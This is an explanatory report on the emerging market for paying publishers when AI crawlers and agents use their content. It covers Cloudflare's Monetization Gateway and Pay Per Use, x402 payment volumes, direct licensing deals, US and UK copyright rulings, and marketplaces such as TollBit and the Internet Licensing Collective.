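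A fourth seller, API2PDF, converts web pages and documents into PDF files. It used to ask users to register and, after the first month, to enter a card number. Cloudflare says these steps drove away more than half of potential customers, though some may have left because they didn't want to pay at all. API2PDF now also accepts requests without an account and charges for the computing each one uses.

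None of the four sellers is a news or magazine publisher selling articles. Stocktwits comes closest, but it sells measurements rather than writing. The Gateway can charge for web pages, so such publishers may join as Cloudflare admits more sellers.

For now, buyers and sellers must be based in the United States. According to VAR/LOG/CZ, a seller also needs a Cloudflare account at least 60 days old, a payment card on file, and a domain that has used Cloudflare's network for at least 30 days. Cloudflare has promised to add other countries but has given no date. Until it does, the British rights holders that Human Native worked with can't use the Gateway unless they have a US business.

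### Giving agents money to spend

An agent can't use the Gateway without a wallet. On 4 August 2026, Cloudflare announced its own, Cloudflare Wallets. According to *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* (Roberts, 2026), users would fund their wallets by bank transfer and Cloudflare would convert the money into stablecoins.

Papper describes an Account Wallet, which a person controls and uses to create Virtual Wallets for agents. Each Virtual Wallet can have an allowance, a list of approved sellers and a maximum payment. For example, a researcher might give an agent $10 and let it spend up to 25 cents at a time. The agent could try dozens of services that cost a few cents each, and the researcher could lose no more than $10.

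These controls address the most obvious worry about letting software spend money, but InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that they apply to each payment separately, not to a sequence of payments. The researcher's agent could make 40 permitted purchases and end up with nothing useful. The allowance limits the loss, but the agent's developer has to prevent the waste. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has added budget and time limits to its own payment service for agents.

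Cloudflare also plans to give agents an optional identity. A company's research agent could have an address such as research.example.cloudflare.pay, so sellers would know which company it works for. Sellers could then limit each company to one free trial. Without identities, a single customer could start dozens of agents and claim a trial for each.

In August, users could only reserve a wallet name, although some news reports described the wallets as already working. According to Cloudflare's documentation, a reserved name could not yet send, receive or hold money. Until Cloudflare adds those functions, buyers need a wallet from another company.

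### How much money has moved

Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base. But this count is a poor measure of trade, because anyone can send money between their own wallets, and the facilitator usually covers the fee.

Ling and colleagues, researchers at three universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, tried to separate real purchases from the rest. They examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They traced where each buyer's money had come from and where the seller sent it.

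In 21% of the payments, the buyer and seller were the same wallet or the money circled within a closed group. Another 64% were between linked wallets, such as wallets that got their first funds from the same source. Only 15% went to a recipient outside any group the researchers could identify.

The fictitious payments made up 54% of the total value, which leaves at most $20.3 million that could be real trade. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to services they could identify from Coinbase's public catalogue, or about $670 a day for all the identified sellers combined.

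The true figure almost certainly lies between the two. The lower one misses sellers that aren't in the catalogue, while the higher one includes every payment the researchers couldn't prove was fictitious. Payments between linked wallets aren't necessarily fraudulent, since a company that manages wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account. But they aren't evidence that independent buyers are paying independent sellers.

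The results for sellers were just as modest. The catalogue listed 25,163 resources on Base, but these had only 811 recipients between them. Of those recipients, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those 624 had earned less than $4 in total.

Companies that study or sell payment services have also published low figures. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, found about $52.7 million in x402 payments across three blockchains and concluded that agents made only a minority of them by volume. Visa puts total x402 payments since the protocol launched at about $15.0 million after adjustments. Visa contributed to a rival protocol and so has some interest in a low number, but its figure falls within the range that Ling and colleagues found.

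This evidence shows how few buyers were using the protocol when Cloudflare adopted it for the Gateway. It all predates the Gateway's beta, so it doesn't measure the Gateway's own sales. Hundreds of x402 sellers have offered agents a price, and most have earned almost nothing. Four Pillars, a research company, argues that nobody knows whether agents would pay, because websites never gave them a way to do so. That is a fair point about most of the web, but not about these sellers.

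Stephanie Cohen, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, told Roberts that the first customers would probably be software developers and AI companies buying data, with ordinary consumers following once companies had built easy-to-use shopping agents. The first sellers fit that forecast, since their services mainly suit developers and businesses. But an agent that can compare dozens of services will also find the free ones, which could hold down prices for any seller whose data is available elsewhere.

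### Accounting and reuse

Stablecoins can create legal and accounting work for the companies that accept them, as VAR/LOG/CZ points out. If the hypothetical magazine from earlier sections sold 50,000 pages a month through the Gateway, it would receive 50,000 separate stablecoin payments, whereas Pay Per Crawl would send it one payment a month. Cloudflare says sellers can exchange stablecoins for ordinary money or spend them directly, but the magazine's accountants would still have to record the income and work out the tax due.

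Reuse is a bigger problem for publishers, as it is with Pay Per Crawl. An agent's operator could pay once for an article and keep using it, or resell it. The payment details in an x402 reply don't cover permitted uses either. A publisher could set those terms in a separate licence, but would have trouble detecting a breach.

Cloudflare accepts this limit. According to VAR/LOG/CZ, the company recommends the Gateway mainly for APIs, tools and data, where each request is a separate use, and directs sellers of reusable content to Pay Per Use. Resale is a small risk for API2PDF because a converted document is normally useful only to the customer who sent it. Stocktwits' data loses value as the market moves, so buyers have to keep buying new data. A publisher could charge in the same way for live sports results or property prices, but if an article stayed useful for years, a buyer that kept a copy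 would pay for it only once.

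## Pay Per Use: paying when content appears in an answer

With Pay Per Use, AI companies pay publishers according to how often they use a piece of content, regardless of how often their crawlers fetch it. Cloudflare announced the system on 1 July 2026 and opened a beta on 30 September. It addresses Conroy's complaint that crawl fees don't reflect how useful a page turns out to be. Cloudflare can see a crawler fetch a page from its network, but it can't count uses by itself because they happen later, on the AI company's servers.

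### From opting in to getting paid

In Pay Per Crawl the site owner names the price, but the new system starts from the buyer's side. Conroy writes that AI companies can "bring their payment models" and offer them to site owners across Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare then handles the billing, payments and reports. Suppose a cookery magazine joins a scheme run by an AI search company:

1. The magazine opts in to the search company's terms.
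2. The search company uses one of the magazine's recipes and reports the use to Cloudflare.
3. Cloudflare bills the search company for the uses it reported.
4. Cloudflare pays the magazine and shows it how the search company used its content.

The magazine can sell to several AI companies this way without negotiating with each, and the search company doesn't have to pay thousands of publishers itself. But the magazine has less say over the price. Conroy mentions no way for an owner to propose different terms, and PPC Land notes that Cloudflare presents itself as the infrastructure provider, leaving AI companies to decide what a use is worth. In July, neither of the first two partners, Ceramic.ai and You.com, had published a price.

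### Ceramic.ai: paying for search results

Ceramic.ai is a start-up that sells web search to companies building AI software. According to its *FAQs*, Anna Patterson, a former Google Search architect, founded the company, which raised $12 million in a seed round led by the venture capital firm NEA. When a customer's agent sends a query, Ceramic returns a ranked list of pages, and the agent's own model writes the answer.

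Ceramic pays publishers who have opted in when their content appears in that list. Press reports described this slightly differently, with Constantin (2026) writing in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* that publishers would receive money when their content shaped an AI answer. Because Ceramic pays one step earlier, a publisher presumably earns the same whether the agent ignores the page or bases the whole answer on it. Counting appearances in the list is sensible because Ceramic knows which pages it returned but usually can't see what a customer's model did with them.

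Pay per use is still a rough measure of value. Conroy expects agents to search dozens of times to answer a single question. If the same page turns up in 12 of those searches, Patterson's promise to pay "every single time" content appears would mean 12 payments for one answer. Publishers would earn more from an agent that searches inefficiently than from one that finds what it needs at once.

Owners who take part also get reports on the most common queries that led to their content, the page and snippet that appeared, and the content's average ranking. A cycling magazine might learn that agents often search for information on e-bike batteries and publish more on the subject. For a small publisher, these reports could be worth more than the fees, at least at first.

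The same information could help publishers manipulate the search results. Ceramic uses lexical search, which matches the words in a query and their synonyms to the words on a page. A site that earns money for each appearance has a reason to fill its pages with the wording of popular queries, as many sites once did to climb Google's rankings. Ceramic would have to detect these pages to avoid paying publishers for poor results.

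### You.com: buying one item when an agent needs it

You.com, which also provides AI search, lets agents buy a specific piece of premium content when they need it, with no upfront commitment. An agent researching a company could buy one analyst's report without subscribing for a year. Conroy doesn't explain who sets the price or how the agent pays.

Cloudflare announced this under the heading of Pay Per Use, but it is closer to charging for access. The agent pays to obtain the report, as it would through the Monetization Gateway. The publisher has less need to trust a later count of uses, because the purchase itself triggers payment. But reuse is still a problem, as it is with the Gateway.

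Cloudflare treats the two arrangements as versions of the same product because it wants to support whatever payment models AI companies test. That may help it attract buyers, but "use" could mean something different in each scheme a publisher joins, making the rates hard to compare.

### One page under both systems

Suppose a magazine publishes a guide to choosing a heat pump. The table compares its monthly income if AI companies pay one cent per fetch or a hundredth of a cent per use. All the numbers are invented.

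| Month | Fetches | Uses | Income at $0.01 per fetch | Income at $0.0001 per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 10 | 1,000 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| New government grant makes the topic popular | 10 | 50,000 | $0.10 | $5.00 |
| Crawlers keep checking, but nobody asks | 100 | 0 | $1.00 | $0 |

At these prices, the magazine earns more under Pay Per Use whenever the page is used more than 100 times per fetch. It also loses no revenue if change signals let crawlers skip wasted visits.

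However, the magazine takes on more of the risk. It receives a fetch fee whether or not anyone needs the page, but a usage fee may arrive months later or never, and the guide costs the same to write either way. A publisher with a large archive can rely on a few popular pages to make up for the rest, but a site with 20 pages may not have any popular ones.

Developers would have different preferences too. A new search company that isn't sure which pages its customers will need can limit its costs by paying only for those it uses. A company with a huge audience would rather pay a cent once for a page and use it 50,000 times, so the buyers that could pay publishers the most under the new system also have the most to lose by joining it.

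### How much a search can pay

Ceramic's prices limit how much it can pay publishers. Its *FAQs* list search from $0.05 per 1,000 queries, compared with a typical $0.30 to more than $10 for similar services. In April 2026 its home page, *The Web Search API Built for LLMs*, gave a price of $0.25, so Ceramic has cut its advertised starting price by 80% while promising to share money with publishers.

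The table shows what publishers might earn if a search company gave them half its revenue and split that half equally among ten results per query. Both assumptions are invented. The final column uses the $500 a month that the hypothetical magazine earned from Pay Per Crawl.

| Price of 1,000 queries | Publisher's fee per appearance | Appearances needed to earn $500 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 (Ceramic's lowest price) | $0.0000025 | 200 million |
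| $0.25 (Ceramic's price in April) | $0.0000125 | 40 million |
| $1 (minimum on the Monetization Gateway) | $0.00005 | 10 million |
| $10 (near the top of Ceramic's market range) | $0.0005 | 1 million |

At Ceramic's lowest price, a page would have to appear in 400 results to earn as much as Pay Per Crawl's minimum fee for a single fetch. In the heat pump example, even the popular month would bring in about 13 cents instead of $5.

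Ceramic could pay more than this for a while by spending its investors' money, and its business customers may pay higher prices. Searches sold through the Monetization Gateway also cost at least 20 times Ceramic's lowest price. TBPN Digest's *Ceramic AI wants to slash web search costs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Patterson, reported that the company was negotiating revenue-sharing deals for material that isn't freely available and planned a premium service. Such deals are probably a better source of income for publishers than ordinary web search, since Ceramic could charge extra for results its rivals don't have.

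### Checking the buyer's count

Southern (2026) writes in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* that publishers are paid for the uses that buyers report. A buyer that reports fewer uses owes less. It may undercount deliberately or because of a faulty log, and it has less reason to look for an error that saves it money. According to ByteByteGo's *How Cloudflare Is Making AI Pay for Content*, Cloudflare calls the system an experiment because uses are hard to measure and verify.

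Conroy's announcement in July didn't describe any audit. Cloudflare could use its crawl records to show that a company fetched a page it claimed never to have had, but not to determine how often the company used it. For sales through the Monetization Gateway, Cloudflare could compare the number of searches that agents paid for with the number Ceramic reported. It would still need Ceramic's logs to check which pages appeared.

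Ceramic has completed two outside audits under SOC 2, a US standard for how service companies protect and handle data. A SOC 2 audit always covers security, but it covers the accuracy of data processing only if the company chooses to include it. Ceramic's *FAQs* don't say whether it did. An audit useful to publishers would take a sample of searches, list the pages that appeared, and trace each page to a payment.

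Publishers could also test Ceramic themselves. Ceramic gives new users 1,000 free queries, and lexical search makes it easy to find a page by its exact words. A newspaper could search for an unusual sentence from one of its articles 1,000 times, note how often the article appeared, and compare the total with Ceramic's next report. The newspaper would need an account that Ceramic couldn't link to it, because a dishonest company could count the test searches correctly and underreport other searches. This wouldn't work as well with a chatbot, which may write a different answer each time and may not show every page it read.

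Low search prices also let publishers cheat. At the invented rate of $0.0001 per use, a publisher could spend five cents on 1,000 searches for its own page and collect ten cents in fees. Ceramic can filter out suspicious queries, as advertising networks filter out fake clicks, but it also has to keep the fee per use below the price of a search or accept the risk. This is the second way its low prices limit what it can pay publishers.

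Ceramic could count correctly and still rank pages unfairly. If two pages answer a query equally well and only one belongs to a publisher who has opted in, Ceramic saves money by returning the free one. No evidence suggests that it does this. The ranking reports would help a publisher notice a sudden drop after joining, though a drop could have many other causes.

Cloudflare has some power over buyers, since it can withdraw a crawler's trusted status if the operator behaves badly. It may also be able to reward openness. In November, Southern reported Prince's idea that sites might charge agents less if they explained their visits. A similar discount for buyers that opened their logs to an auditor would cost publishers some revenue but give them a reliable count.

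### Answers that draw on several sources

Paying for search results avoids a harder problem that comes with paying for the answer itself. Suppose a local newspaper spends three months uncovering a council's misuse of funds. A national news site rewrites the story, and an encyclopedia adds a paragraph. An assistant reads all three and writes a four-sentence answer, mostly in the national site's wording.

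An equal split gives each publisher a third. Dividing the money by similarity of wording favours the national site, although none of the three would have had a story without the newspaper. Charging a fee for each article that contributes to an answer, which New Digital Age calls "pay-per-inference", avoids splitting a fixed sum, but someone must still decide what counts as a contribution.

Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which manages advertising for online publishers, prefers payment based on value. In Briefly's *WTF is pay per 'demonstrated' value in AI content licensing?*, he proposes a fee that depends on how much a source contributed to the answer and how much the query was worth. Advice on choosing a mortgage, for example, might earn more than a football score. Bannister calls this model the most complicated but by far the best, and compares it to the way the US organisations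 ASCAP and BMI license music.

Some companies say they can measure how much each source contributes to an answer. Fanatical Futurist's *The guy behind the internet's business model wants to stop AI's shoplifting* (2024) describes a plan by Bill Gross of the start-up ProRata to break an AI system's output into components, trace where they came from, and give each copyright holder a percentage. Publishers would have to agree that the percentages measured the right thing. A method based on similar wording can show which source an answer resembles, but not whether the model could have written the answer without it.

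An AI company could test this directly by removing one source, generating the answer again and seeing what changed. But if the newspaper and the national site both report the missing sum, removing either one leaves the answer intact. The test would then credit both with zero contribution, even though the answer depended on at least one of them. The company could instead test every combination of sources, but ten sources would require 1,024 versions of an answer that may have earned a fraction of a cent.

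Ceramic's cruder method may therefore be more practical for now. Publishers can understand it, and an auditor could check it. The drawback is that the newspaper earns no more for three months of reporting than the site that rewrote its story in an hour.

### Small buyers and untouched training

Conroy describes Ceramic and You.com as "top AI companies", though Ceramic is a start-up that has raised only $12 million. If Ceramic gave publishers half its revenue at its lowest price, it would need 40 billion searches a year, or about 110 million a day, to pay them a total of $1 million. OpenAI's fee for change signals doesn't cover content, and Google already gets pages for free through search.

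More buyers would help popular sites first. ByteByteGo notes that payment by use does little for a small site whose main problem is that nobody finds it. Cloudflare's response to this problem is the reporting, which shows such a site what people are asking and could help it appear more often. Conroy acknowledges that Cloudflare doesn't yet know how the system will work at internet scale, and promises to share what it learns.

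Pay Per Use wouldn't pay publishers for training even if many search companies joined and reported honestly, because a developer has no use to report when its model answers without retrieving a page. A developer can avoid usage fees by training on a page whose facts rarely change, then answering questions without retrieving it. Publishers who join Pay Per Use therefore need to refuse training or charge for it separately. Conroy doesn't say whether Ceramic's customers may train their models on the results they receive.

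The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) predicts that publishers will end up with a mix of payment models suited to different kinds of demand, including pay-per-use. For training, a publisher can still agree a price before handing over its archive.

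## Direct licences, court settlements and rival marketplaces

Publishers that agree a price before handing over their archives usually sign a direct licence, a private contract with one AI company. These contracts account for the largest known payments by AI companies for news. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 since 2023, while The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) features a longer list kept by Rob Kelly. No public register exists, and the two counts probably include different kinds of deal.

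### Recent deals

The newest licensing deal is between Condé Nast and Meta. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported on 30 November that Roger Lynch had disclosed it at a company meeting before leaving as Condé Nast's chief executive earlier that month. The deal runs for several years at a secret price. Meta had just launched its assistant Muse in the UK with several retailers as partners, and David Buttle told Davies that good writing about products and lifestyle could support Muse's shopping features.

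Anthropic first paid a news publisher in the same month. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, names the Associated Press as the seller and notes that Anthropic had relied for years on the argument that training needs no licence, while its rivals paid.

The best recent figure is from Meta's deal with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post. The Journal reported in March 2026 that Meta would pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years. According to the passage quoted in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026), Meta may retrieve new articles for its users and train on other material, such as archives. Both companies confirmed the deal but not the terms, and "up to" suggests that part of the money depends on unpublished conditions.

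News Corp had already licensed its content to OpenAI in 2024, in a five-year deal reportedly worth more than $250 million, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*. If both reports are right, News Corp could earn about $100 million a year from the two licences.

People Inc., a US magazine publisher, chose a simpler arrangement with Meta. Its chief innovation officer called the arrangement an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", so nobody has to count fetches or uses, but the publisher earns no extra if Meta's products become more popular. People Inc. reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, but did not give Meta's share.

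Cloudflare presents these deals as evidence of a working market, but it considers licensing unlikely to fully replace the income publishers are losing from referrals, advertising and affiliate links (Weiss and colleagues). Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) reports that publishers with direct deals at first received more clicks from AI products than those without, but had lost almost all of that advantage by the end of 2025.

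### Why small publishers are left out

Brookings describes the typical seller as a publisher that has a national or global brand and could afford to sue. Almost none of the sellers are local newspapers, regional broadcasters or publishers in languages other than English.

Part of the reason is that each contract has a fixed cost. Suppose a deal costs each side $50,000 in legal and technical work. That is 0.1 per cent of the most Meta would pay News Corp in a year. A local newspaper with a thousandth as much material, paid at the same rate, would receive at most $50,000 a year and spend its whole first year's fee on the deal. The developer would have to repeat the work with hundreds of newspapers to get as much material as one large group can supply, which is why Human Native wanted to pool small publishers' data.

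In *Publishers urged to embrace future where bot readers provide majority of revenue* (Tobitt, 2026), TollBit co-founder Toshit Panigrahi says that local news and specialist trade publications command a premium because they are hard to replace. A developer might need only four or five of ten similar articles about Donald Trump, but only one reporter may have covered a town's council meeting. If Panigrahi is right, the cost of contracts is a bigger obstacle for small publishers than the quality of their content, and a marketplace could help by reducing that cost.

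Google is testing a way to pay publishers without negotiating a price. Mohanadasan (2026) reports in *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page* that Google pays publishers in the pilot a monthly amount without showing how it calculated the figure. This would be cheap to extend to small sites, but their owners couldn't tell whether the payment was fair.

### US rulings on training

An AI company also has less reason to buy a licence if the law lets it copy without one. In the United States, that depends mainly on fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the work. Three federal trial judges applied the rule to AI training in 2025 and reached different conclusions.

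In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database to build a search tool. The tool did not generate text, and it competed directly with Thomson Reuters. Ross appealed, and a federal appeals court heard the case that December.

In June, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and he allowed that too. But he refused to excuse the millions of copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries and kept in a permanent collection.

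Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors. He stressed that the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence. In his view, training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works, even if none copies a particular book.

The judges also disagreed on whether losing a training fee counts as harm. Alsup and Chhabria said it did not. If it did, owners could always show harm by pointing to the fee they wanted, which assumes that the developer needed a licence. Bibas counted the effect on a potential market for AI training data. On his approach, a busy marketplace for licences would strengthen publishers' legal case, and even modest sales could help.

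### The $1.5 billion settlement

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated copies. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval later that month. That is about $3,100 per book for roughly 482,000 books, before legal fees, and the author and publisher often share the payment. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files.

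The settlement covers Anthropic's conduct up to 25 August 2025, including downloading the listed books and training on them. It doesn't license future training or settle claims about its models' output. It is therefore a poor guide to the market price of a book as training data, since Anthropic was mainly paying to avoid a verdict.

That verdict could have been ruinous, because US law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work, with the highest awards reserved for wilful infringement. For 482,000 books, the minimum comes to about $362 million and the maximum to more than $72 billion. But owners can claim these fixed damages only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office in time. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, but the list included only 482,000 books because it left out duplicates and books without a timely registration or a standard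 book number.

### How legal risk affects the price

The most a developer should pay for a licence is roughly the cost of getting the material some other way, plus the chance of losing a lawsuit multiplied by what the loss would cost. A developer that sees a 10% chance of losing $200 million to a large newspaper group should be willing to pay up to $20 million to remove that risk. A small website that never registered copyright in its articles might win $20,000 for its actual losses, so removing the same 10% risk is worth only $2,000, which is less than a lawyer would charge to draft the contract.

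Alsup's ruling reduces both parts of the sum for training on books. A developer can buy a used copy, scan it and train on it, so it has little reason to pay an author much more than the cost of doing that. The ruling is less clear about web pages, which a developer neither buys nor takes from a pirate library, but copying an open page costs almost nothing.

Retrieval gives publishers a stronger position than training does. The book cases were about training, and Alsup noted that the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies. An assistant that fetches a new article and repeats much of it may compete with the newspaper more directly, and it needs continued access to fetch later articles. This may help explain why, according to The Media Copilot, training is becoming less common in licensing deals.

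Brookings objects to pricing retrieval and training separately. A model can summarise a retrieved article only because it learned to write from earlier ones, so a fee for retrieval alone leaves the training material unpaid for. The essay warns that publishers who accept today's terms as final may give up larger claims that courts have yet to decide. That warning is sensible for a publisher with a strong case, but a small publisher that can't afford to sue has less to gain by waiting.

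The largest open dispute over news is the New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, who argue that their copying was fair use. Wagman (2026), in *AI is consuming human knowledge*, quotes newly unsealed filings in which an OpenAI researcher told the company's president, Greg Brockman, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall". Brockman replied, "ah nice". The exchange could hurt OpenAI because bypassing a paywall is harder to defend than copying an open page, but it doesn't settle whether training is fair use.

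Lawsuits can also end in licences. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI through a commercial deal.

### The UK position

British law has no general fair use rule, and its exception for analysing text and data by computer covers only non-commercial research. A company that copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial model therefore normally needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed allowing such training unless the copyright owner opted out. Musicians, authors and publishers objected strongly, and in a March 2026 report the government dropped the proposal as its preferred option without choosing another.

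Brookings reports that a House of Lords committee urged the government to rule out any new copyright exception for AI training and focus on licensing, transparency and enforcement. The government doesn't have to follow that advice.

Without a new exception, developers still need a licence from sellers, but only for copying done in the UK. The picture agency Getty Images dropped its main training claim against the British developer Stability AI because it couldn't show that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy. If higher courts agree, a developer can train abroad and offer the model to British users without buying a British licence.

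### Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace

Microsoft opened its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes the marketplace as a way for publishers to license premium content to companies building AI products while keeping control of that content. The marketplace sells content for "grounding", or giving a model reliable text to base an answer on. According to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft launches Publisher Content Marketplace for AI licensing*, publishers set the terms, AI companies choose what to license for a particular purpose, and payment depends on use.

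This resembles Pay Per Use, except that the seller proposes the terms. Publishers also receive reports on where their content was most valuable, which would help them set a price next time.

Most of the early participants were large. MediaPost's *Microsoft AI Licensing Content Framework Gives Publishers Revenue Stream* names Condé Nast, the Associated Press, Vox Media and four other US publishers among the companies that helped design the system, including its pricing. Microsoft tested it with its own assistant, Copilot, and named Yahoo as an early outside buyer. Microsoft has an advantage over Cloudflare because it runs a large AI product and can buy from its own marketplace from the start.

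That advantage also creates a conflict, because Microsoft runs the marketplace, buys from it and competes with publishers for readers' attention. Brookings calls this a double bind, in which the companies whose AI products reduce publishers' traffic also control the licensing systems that publishers turn to for replacement income. (Google and Microsoft both donate to the Brookings Institution.) Microsoft has not published how much the marketplace has paid out.

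### Amazon's firewall

In February 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon had told publishers about plans for a marketplace where they could sell content to AI companies. In June, Amazon's cloud business released a more limited tool, much closer to Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway.

AWS added the tool to its web firewall for customers of CloudFront, its content delivery network. Site owners set a base price per page and can vary it by section, by type of bot and by whether the bot has proved its identity. As with the Gateway, bots pay the owner directly through x402. Owners can attach licence terms to each set of pages, which Pay Per Crawl's price headers don't allow. AWS takes no cut of the sale and charges only its normal firewall fees.

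AWS named no buyers at the launch and published no payouts. An early trial shows that a large number of 402 responses can mean little. Classmethod's *I Tried Returning 402 Payment Required with AWS WAF Monetize* (2026) describes three internet addresses that together sent the company's technology blog about 870,000 requests a day while posing as an old version of Chrome. A Classmethod engineer set a price of one cent a request whenever an address made more than 100 requests in a minute.

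If the bot had paid for every request, the total would have been about $8,700 a day. But the engineer ran the tool in test mode, so no real payments were possible, and warned that a 402 response doesn't make a bot stop sending requests. If this bot neither paid nor stopped, the next step would be to block it.

The engineer also pointed out that if the firewall wrongly runs a silent check on a human reader's browser, the browser will usually pass. But if it wrongly asks for a cent in cryptocurrency, almost no ordinary reader could pay, so the charge would block them. This makes it risky to charge disguised bots, because they are the hardest to tell from people.

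### TollBit

TollBit sells access to pages one at a time. When an AI company's bot requests an article, the site redirects it to TollBit, which asks for a fee set by the publisher. As Digiday reported in 2025, publishers can charge for each query instead of each crawl. The service is free for publishers and doesn't depend on Cloudflare's network.

TollBit's founders hope to sell to companies that are too small for direct licences. Co-founder Olivia Joslin gave Tobitt the example of a developer with five staff and $2 million in funding, which can't negotiate with every publisher and isn't worth a large publisher's time. TollBit offers such a buyer faster access as well as permission. Panigrahi said that scraping a protected article might take four to 64 seconds and several attempts, while a paid request could take a tenth of a second.

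TollBit is also the only one of these marketplaces with a published range of payouts. Digiday's *The Washington Post’s Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money* quotes Panigrahi's figures from spring 2026. Nearly 20% of almost 7,000 sites, or just under 1,400, had earned something, from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Panigrahi did not give an average, and a few large sites could account for most of the total.

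The company's traffic figures suggest that most of the earnings are near the bottom of that range. TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* reports that 2.6 billion bots were sent to its paywall in the first half of 2026. Spread evenly over 7,000 sites, that is about 62,000 a month per site. If every bot paid a tenth of a cent, the average site would earn $62 a month, and at one cent it would earn $620. Many bots presumably left without paying, so a site earning tens of thousands must have had far more traffic than average or charged much higher prices.

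Joslin told Tobitt that the revenue was "not going to make their year", though she expected AI visitors to become publishers' main source of income eventually. One obstacle is scraping that bypasses or ignores robots.txt. TollBit counted 1.9 billion such scrapes in the same six months.

### RSL and the Internet Licensing Collective

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025, is a standard for writing licence terms that software can read. A website owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of terms. The file can allow free use, require credit, or set a fee for each crawl or each AI answer that uses the content. The terms can specify permitted uses, which a price alone does not, but publishing them doesn't force anyone to accept them.

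The organisation behind the standard also negotiates collectively for its members. It is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). On 12 November 2026 it announced its first buyer, Yahoo, which will use members' content in its AI search product, Scout. It has more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms as members, according to a launch statement quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026).

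Yahoo pays one fee for access to everything in the collective. Co-founder Doug Leeds wouldn't tell Guaglione the amount, but said it was tied to revenue, with a percentage that rises as the buyer's revenue grows. A start-up can therefore join cheaply and pay more if its product succeeds. Publishers agreed on rules for dividing the fee instead of setting individual prices.

Those rules are based on how much content a product uses and how it does so. According to the extract in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), they also depend on whether the answer credits the publisher, and using an article only to check a fact may earn less than other uses. This is more precise than Ceramic's payment for each appearance in a list of results, and it requires more detailed records from Yahoo.

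The deal shows that at least one company will pay for a collective licence, but Yahoo was an unusually friendly first customer because it publishes a lot of content itself and had supported RSL as a publisher when the standard launched. A sale to OpenAI or Google would be much stronger evidence of demand, since neither needs the collective to reach most of the web.

On the day of the announcement, the consultancy Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate comes from an economic model that assumes a bargaining position publishers don't yet have. ProRata already shares a higher percentage, half its revenue, with publishers, but this may still be a small sum because the company is small.

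### What a small publisher could earn

The table compares the published figures for each route with what they imply for a local newspaper with a few reporters and an ordinary website.

| Route | Published payments | Implication for a small publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Direct licence | Up to $50 million a year for News Corp | Usually no offer |
| Anthropic settlement | About $3,100 a book before fees | Nothing for web articles |
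| Microsoft's marketplace | None | No basis for an estimate |
| Amazon's firewall tool | None | No basis for an estimate |
| TollBit | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 20% of sites | Probably nothing; perhaps hundreds of dollars a month if bots pay |
| Internet Licensing Collective | None; Yahoo's fee is secret | About $333 a year for every $1 million shared, if split equally |

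The collective's figure is probably too high for a small newspaper. Its members include large platforms, and the rules reward use, so a site that rarely appears in Scout's answers would receive less than an equal share. For the newspaper to earn $500 a month from an equal split among 3,000 members, the collective would need to distribute $18 million a year.

TollBit has the best evidence of income for smaller sites, but about four in five of them had earned nothing when Panigrahi gave his figures. A newspaper that did earn money, at $300 a month, would make $3,600 a year, which might pay for some freelance articles but not a reporter's salary.

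A trade publisher with 500 reports on industrial refrigeration might do better than the newspaper despite having fewer readers. Its material is hard to replace, and a business customer may value one correct answer at far more than a cent. At $2 a report, 150 sales a month would earn the same $300. None of the marketplaces has published sales by type of publisher, so there is no evidence yet that buyers pay such prices.
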